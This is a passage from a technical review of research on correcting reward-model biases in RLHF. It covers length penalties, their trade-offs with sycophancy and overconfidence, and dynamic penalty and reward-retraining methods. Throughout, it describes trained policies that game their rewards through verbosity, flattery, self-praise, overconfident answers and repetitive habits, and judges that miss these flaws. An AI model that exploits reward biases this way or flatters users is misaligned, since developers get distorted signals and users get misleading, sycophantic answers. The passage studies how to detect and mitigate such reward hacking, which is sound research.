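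The criterion for contaminated success can also flag corrections that do no harm. A length correction that also made the policy less sycophantic would count as a contaminated success because sycophancy shifted. With real samples, a shift counts when it exceeds the margin of error, which shrinks as the developer collects more responses, so almost any effective correction would look contaminated in a large enough test. Lamparth and colleagues offer an alternative tolerance based on the size of the effect, which seems better suited to deciding whether a shift matters.

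Averages can also hide a change. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and it states 90% confidence in the right answers and 60% in the wrong ones. If training swapped the two figures, mean confidence would stay at 75%, but the policy would be badly misleading. Lamparth and colleagues reply that the biases developers usually correct, such as length and overconfidence, do show up in averages. That is reasonable for length but less so for sycophancy, since agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong have opposite effects on quality.

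### Why length is tied to confidence and sycophancy

Language models can write more when they are uncertain, because they hedge and qualify their answers. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to correct answers that express doubt. If a developer adds a length penalty, dropping a hedge raises the reward for two reasons, since the answer sounds more confident and is also shorter.

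A penalty on length would favour sycophantic responses in the data analysed by Lamparth and colleagues. They studied 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that a language model judged to endorse the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the responding model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

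The link between response length and sycophancy depends on how sycophancy is measured. Each model also gave a separate one-word verdict on the author, and verdicts in the author's favour were not reliably associated with the length of the open-ended response. The two measures agreed on only 72% of responses. An earlier abstract by Lamparth and colleagues described a link that reversed direction when human and language-model judges disagreed, but the current paper no longer makes this claim.

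By contrast, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other. In that setting, a length correction might also reduce sycophancy. Developers therefore have to measure how the two biases interact in their own policy.

### A length penalty in GRPO training

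To observe substitution in a full training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward was

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

Here r is the score from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based Skywork model. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value, and trained for 600 steps.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA. Each policy gave an answer and the probability that it was correct, and another language model compared the answer with the reference answer. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check general ability. To test sycophancy, they questioned each policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one. The separation score in the table is the probability that a random right answer has a higher stated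 confidence than a random wrong one.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

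With λ = 8, responses became shorter and MMLU accuracy held up, so a developer who checked only these two measures would have approved the penalty. But the policy answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly and expressed slightly more confidence in its answers. Sycophancy did not change significantly, perhaps because the starting model was already so sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, in which the pressure moved to confidence.

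They rule out ordinary RLHF as the cause of the damage because confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels with λ = 0. They also rule out the possibility that the policy was only expressing the same certainty with higher numbers. That would not have changed how well its confidence scores separated right from wrong answers, but the scores became worse at this.

#### How much of the effect was substitution

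Without the penalty, mean stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points, and with λ = 8 the gap was 43 points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence for only 4. Overcorrection would explain most of this increase, since the penalty may have removed something that helped the policy answer open-ended questions. But the confidence shift is statistically significant, which is enough under the paper's definitions to change the label from overcorrection to harmful substitution.

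The label also applies only if confidence is a spurious feature. Stated confidence did help predict which answers were right across the set of questions. But the definition concerns responses to the same prompt, and the experiment does not test whether confidence predicts correctness among those responses.

The reward model's scores on the trained policy's responses would give more direct evidence. If the pressure moved onto confidence, the scores should depend more strongly on confidence after the penalty, with length held fixed. Lamparth and colleagues propose this test but did not run it. They also did not count refusals, and they consider an increase in refusals unlikely because the grader compared answers with reference answers. That comparison doesn't rule out an increase, since a refusal would fail it and lower measured accuracy.

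The experiment used one dataset, one reward model and one policy. The average accuracy of 0.41 has a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Most of the changes at λ = 4 are within the margin of error.

Two other papers offer some support. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports PPO runs with the same kind of penalty on three other language models, using a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the policies became too quick to refuse. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure shifting to a different untargeted feature, but the earlier paper did not compare refusals with those of an unpenalised policy. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) tested the same Skywork model and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a language-model judge disliked, including invented supporting details.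 The reward model therefore has many other biases that a policy could exploit, although that test did not cover confidence.

#### Whether a fixed penalty represents learned corrections

In the paper's theory, a correction subtracts the reliance that the developer has estimated. The experiment instead subtracts a fixed amount per token, and Lamparth and colleagues did not estimate how strongly the scores depended on length for these prompts. It is therefore unclear whether λ = 8 removed a length bias or replaced it with a larger one in the opposite direction. The second outcome would not count as a correction under their definition, which requires the reliance on length to move closer to zero.

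Judging by the response lengths, the penalty appears to have been too strong. Unpenalised training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, though the limit of 256 tokens per response left little room for growth. With λ = 8, responses ended 22 tokens below their starting length. A milder penalty might have cancelled the growth with less harm, and the results for λ = 4 are consistent with that.

Lamparth and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that the penalty has the same form as their standard correction and differs only in how the coefficient is chosen. They also show that a length-penalised version of DPO has the same ideal solution as a fixed penalty on its implicit reward. The experiment is directly relevant to developers who use such penalties, as in the *Rufus-Air* recipe. It is less informative about projection or retraining, which change the reward in ways that a per-token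 penalty does not. Repeating the GRPO runs with a projected reward model, and measuring confidence afterwards, would test those methods more fairly.

### Published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' length calibration and Fein and colleagues' projection on the five reward models used to develop the projection. They generated 64 responses to each prompt with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and selected the one each reward model scored highest, before and after correction. Calibration nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length across all prompts, but not among responses to the same prompt. The table gives the correlation within each prompt's 64 responses for general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate (%) of responses selected with the corrected model over those selected with the original, and accuracy (%) on mathematics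 problems.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, projected | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4 | 54.4 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7 | 46.2 | 71.5 | 67.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
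| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | 66.2 |

After calibration, four of the five models favoured shorter answers to general instructions. On mathematics, all five favoured longer ones, and the correlation with length was stronger than before for every model except DeBERTa. Calibration significantly lowered the win rate for two models and raised it for two. Projection lowered it only for the Allen Institute model.

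These results show that a correction can pass one test and still fail when a developer uses the reward model to select responses. They do not show substitution, because length was the only feature Lamparth and colleagues measured. The researchers say the failures could be either overcorrection or harmful substitution. The calibrated win rates are also within two points of 50%, and the length adjustment is imperfect. For one model that followed instructions about length, the length-adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the length requested.

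Correlations within prompts reveal this particular failure without any optimisation, since they are computed from ordinary samples by the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend a version of linear reliance that first subtracts each prompt's average from both the scores and the features, so that differences between prompts don't affect the correction.

### Thirty published methods

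Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had shown a clean success. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. Two of those five are the calibration and projection papers, and the evidence against them comes from the re-evaluation above.

Another twelve, including ODIN, reward model ensembles, FiMi-RM, RRM and Crome, reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. Crome came closer than most because it measured refusals of harmless requests under best-of-N. The refusal rate was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with the uncorrected reward model at every N. For the remaining thirteen, including PAR and DIR, the survey found no measurement that isolates the correction's effect on the policy's quality.

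*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) generates pairs of responses designed to separate content from verbosity, and trains the reward model on them. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the resulting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a standard reward model, and gave shorter answers. Weaker optimisation alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. But Kim and colleagues did not report what happened to confidence or sycophancy, which is a typical omission. Their length-controlled test of the reward model also used only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, so a model that penalised length too heavily would do well on it.

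The survey shows that measurements are missing, but it does not show that substitution occurred. Many of these methods may have improved their policies without important side effects. The most notable gap is that none of the 30 papers measured confidence in the optimised policy's responses, although a length correction is likely to affect it. The later training results for BiasReducer also omit confidence.

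### What developers should report

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a correction run best-of-N, or a short period of PPO or GRPO, with both the original and the corrected reward. The reported results should include at least the changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should not use the same criteria as the reward being optimised, or it may repeat the reward model's errors.

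Since the outcome can depend on the starting model, they ask for tests with at least two reference policies from different model families. They also ask for the spread of the scores before and after correction, because a correction that shrinks the rewards weakens optimisation at the same β. If quality falls, the developer should try partial corrections. The developer can also estimate the correction on two audit sets, for example one labelled by people and one by a language model, and see whether the outcome changes.

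Benchmark developers would have to support these tests, since a leaderboard of accuracy on fixed pairs cannot include them. Much of the work takes little compute with best-of-N. A developer can sample responses once from each reference policy, select among them with each of the two rewards, and measure every feature on the selected responses. Reinforcement learning can still produce responses that these samples do not contain, so a correction intended for long training runs must also be tested during training.

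## Correcting the reward while the policy is training

A developer who corrects a reward model before training has to guess which biases the policy will exploit. During training, the policy drifts away from the responses the reward model was trained on, and Lamparth and colleagues warn that the correction itself may push the policy toward features that nobody measured. The developer can instead keep examining the policy's current responses and adjust the reward during training.

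### Writing penalties during training

Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues propose, keeps the original reward model and adds a changing list of penalties. A large language model, the proposer, writes the penalties, and a smaller one, the judge, applies them:

1. Every five training steps, the proposer reads 32 responses from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees their scores and whether each advantage is positive or negative.
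2. It looks for a flaw that high-scoring responses share and describes it as a rule that the judge can check on a single response. The flaw must appear in responses to at least two prompts.
3. Another language-model call discards the rule if an existing penalty already covers it. Each cycle adds at most one penalty.
4. The judge checks every new response against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

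Policy training continues while the proposer works, using the reward

reward model's score − 0.5 · (number of penalties triggered)

The penalty's effect on the advantages depends on how common the behaviour is. If a share q of the responses to a prompt trigger the penalty, their advantages fall by 0.5(1 − q) and the others rise by 0.5q. The fall is 0.45 points when 10% of responses trigger it and 0.2 points when 60% do. If every response triggers it, the penalty is constant and has no effect, so Dynalize has to penalise a behaviour before it appears in every response.

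A penalty of 0.5 is also too small to cancel a strong bias. It offsets the bonus that a reward model would learn from a 62–38 split among annotators. The 0.64-point bonus for lists in the Skywork pairs would only shrink to 0.14 points.

In the four-response example, suppose the proposer first penalises responses with a length of 2. This lowers B from 2.6 to 2.1, so D now ranks first. At β = 1, mean quality rises slightly, from 1.12 to 1.14, but mean confidence also rises, from 0.50 to 0.59. If the proposer detects this and penalises every response with a confidence of 1 or more, mean confidence falls to 0.44 and mean quality rises to 1.22. Repeated correction can therefore undo a shift that an earlier correction caused. But B ranks first again, just ahead of the best response, A, so very strong optimisation would still converge on the wrong response.

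### Counselling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and creative writing. For counselling, the reward model had learned from the judgements of clinical psychologists. They measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy talks to a simulated patient and a language model rates the conversation from 1 to 6. For creative writing, the reward model had learned from human preferences between stories, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rated the policy's stories from 0 to 100.

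| Task | Training reward | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, steps 150–200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the proxy reward kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Opening one reply this way is harmless, but a counsellor who does it in most replies sounds mechanical. Under Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until the list of penalties included one that explicitly covered this habit.

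The collapse was more extreme in creative writing. By the end of training without penalties, almost all stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Repetition also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the Reddit forum behind the prompts by name rose from 1% to 59%.

Another counselling experiment used longer conversations, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each new reply with the earlier ones in its input, so it could in principle have penalised repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell when the policy was trained with the reward model alone, but they stayed high with Dynalize.

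### Does the higher peak show a new direction?

Damping alone could delay the decline in quality but should not raise the peak. Yet Dynalize's best checkpoint beat the best ordinary one by 0.23 points on MindEval and 3.2 on EQ-Bench.

Comparing maxima slightly favours a run that stays near its peak for longer, because it has more chances of a lucky evaluation. But Dynalize's average over the last 50 steps also exceeds the ordinary run's best single checkpoint on both tasks (3.84 to 3.69 and 60.8 to 58.9), so a real change of direction is likely. Some doubt remains because Baldo and colleagues report one run per setting and do not compare runs at equal KL or against a stronger KL penalty.

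The improvement in counselling was also uneven, and Dynalize mostly steered the policy away from formulaic writing. In late training, about half of the gain on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid templates. That score rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy and competence rose only from 3.54 to 3.73.

The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark conversations. Two other judges also preferred Dynalize, by 0.46 and 0.64 points in late training compared with GLM's 0.45, so the result does not depend on using GLM as the judge. But Dynalize also adds information about quality from the proposer, and a run with a fixed list of general writing rules would show how much of the gain comes instead from tracking the policy's current behaviour.

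### Judges, unnamed behaviours and growing lists

The judge can also be biased. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding a known bias to a language-model judge's scores. One judge graded each response against a rubric, and another added 0.5 points if it found a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset.

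Evaluation by a language model did not always reveal the damage. Among policies trained to follow instructions, the one rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, against 33.3 for the one trained without the added bias. Yet on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator shared some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy. The same could happen with Dynalize if its judge and the benchmark's judge miss the same flaw.

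Some biases also take a long time to appear. In the instruction-following runs, the policy began to exploit a preference for certain words at step 116, for a format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478. The features it exploited sooner had occurred more often in good responses early in training. These features may be hard for a proposer to distinguish from quality, and a run of 200 steps may be too short to reveal the ones exploited later.

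Penalties are much more reliable when reward hacking is detected accurately. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), flat penalties for detected hacks kept hacking below 20% while the true reward continued to improve. But such penalties require knowing the true reward or whether a response is a hack, and in counselling, Dynalize's judge has only the proposer's description.

The proposer can also miss a behaviour because it sees only 32 of the 512 responses in a step. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of responses, regardless of the prompt, the sample will include it for at least two prompts 84% of the time, compared with 4% for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses. Rare but serious errors are therefore likely to go unnoticed for some time. The proposer also has to recognise the flaws it sees. Most of its 20 counselling penalties concern style and conversational technique, and none concerns false information.

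Common behaviours persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed on the list, which tended to grow. A longer list makes the judge's task harder, and the judge has to apply it to every response. Penalties can also overlap. Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, target explanations of why a symptom matters or a technique works. If several are active at once, a single explanation loses half a point for each, and the policy may stop explaining things that a patient needs to know.

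### Retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours

If the reward model itself learned to penalise these behaviours, the judge would be unnecessary. Baldo and colleagues tested this with about 15,000 new preference pairs from the counselling run. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile, while the rejected response to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000, trained a new reward model on the combined set, and used it to train a new policy.

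MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. When the researchers added Dynalize to the new reward model, its proposer found 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the original ones. However, several seem similar to the originals, including those for asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words. Others suggest that the new reward model had overcorrected. Many of the original penalties had targeted padding, whereas the proposer now penalised closing replies of a word or two that seemed dismissive.

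Part of the reason for the failure may be that the researchers used the old reward model to choose the preferred response in each pair, so any bias that the proposer had not named could enter the new labels. Accuracy on the test set also barely changed, from 78.5% for the old model to 78.6% for the new one, so this average can't be used to predict what a policy will exploit. One round of retraining was not enough in this experiment. The researchers did not test repeated rounds with fresh human labels on the policy's own responses, which would be more expensive.

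### Reweighting the original comparisons

Retraining can also follow the policy without anyone naming a behaviour. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the original comparisons and give more influence to responses that the current policy is likely to write. In theory, they multiply the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by an importance weight

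[π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)] / [π_ref(y⁺|x) · π_ref(y⁻|x)]

π_ref is the model that wrote the responses. If the current policy is twice as likely as π_ref to write each response in a pair, the pair's weight is 4. With enough data, the weighted loss matches the loss on comparisons between the current policy's own responses. This helps when a reward model cannot be accurate everywhere, because the weights determine where its errors fall.

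Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be too slow, so the method alternates between long periods of PPO and retraining. After each round, it measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. On the TL;DR summarisation task, three rounds raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy from 80.5% to 89.6%. In a timing test, total training time grew from 549 to 653 minutes.

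The Pythia policy also reached a higher gold reward than PPO at a given KL, even when the researchers tuned PPO's KL penalty. This suggests that the correction changes the direction in which the policy moves, but the importance weights may not be the main reason. Raw weights vary so widely that a few pairs could dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues cap them at 10 and raise them to the power 0.001. No pair's weight can then exceed about 1.002, and even a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely keeps a weight of about 0.9.

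An ablation with a single random seed separates some of the causes. Ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%, and moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Most of the gain therefore came from the new KL reference. On the exact path of policies, moving the reference in this way changes only the strength of optimisation:

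π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(2r/β)

Two rounds with the same reward are equivalent to one round with half the β. A retrained reward model can change the direction of optimisation, but the ablation doesn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so it is unclear how much the weighting contributes.

Reweighting cannot remove a bias the annotators shared or add comparisons missing from the dataset. The method also needs the probability of each response under the model that generated it, which developers often cannot obtain for public preference data.

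### Reading the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model information about the policy itself. Their method, R2M, takes the policy's last-layer hidden states, one vector for each token of the prompt and response. A small attention module uses the reward model's embedding h to pick out relevant information from these vectors and produces a second embedding, h_policy. The reward head then reads a mixture:

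ω · h + (1 − ω) · h_policy

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls to 0.6 or 0.7 during training, so the policy's hidden states gradually gain influence. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats them as preferred and rejected, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss term favours scores that set the best responses in a group apart from the rest. This step updates only the attention module and the reward head, which keeps the overhead low.

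These pairs contain no new human judgements. If the reward model overrates length, the highest-scoring response will often be long, and the update could reinforce the bias. R2M depends on the hidden states containing information that corrects such errors. There is some evidence that they do, since responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states in the deeper layers than responses with different labels.

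The researchers tested R2M with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on TL;DR.

| Training method | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted win rate | AlpacaEval, average length | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
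| RLOO | 28.4% | 2,186 | 75.3% |
| RLOO, updating only the reward head | 31.0% | 2,150 | 66.9% |
| RLOO with an untrained R2M module | 24.4% | 2,366 | 50.6% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% | 2,011 | 81.6% |

Updating the head on the reward model's own rankings helped slightly on AlpacaEval but hurt on TL;DR, so R2M's gains seem to depend on the hidden states. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.4%. After training, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs had risen from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen2.5 policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy.

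With R2M, the Llama policy wrote shorter answers than with ordinary RLOO and won more often after adjustment for length. It also moved further from the reference policy, so damping does not explain the improvement. A change of direction is the more natural explanation, although Huang and colleagues do not compare benchmark results at equal KL. They prove that the upper bound on reward error is smaller for R2M than for an ordinary reward model if the combined hidden states align with an ideal representation, but this does not guarantee that the error itself is smaller.

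R2M also makes the reward model harder to audit, because the same text can receive different scores as the policy changes. To find out whether the reward model favours length or flattery, a developer has to test it again with hidden states from each policy checkpoint.
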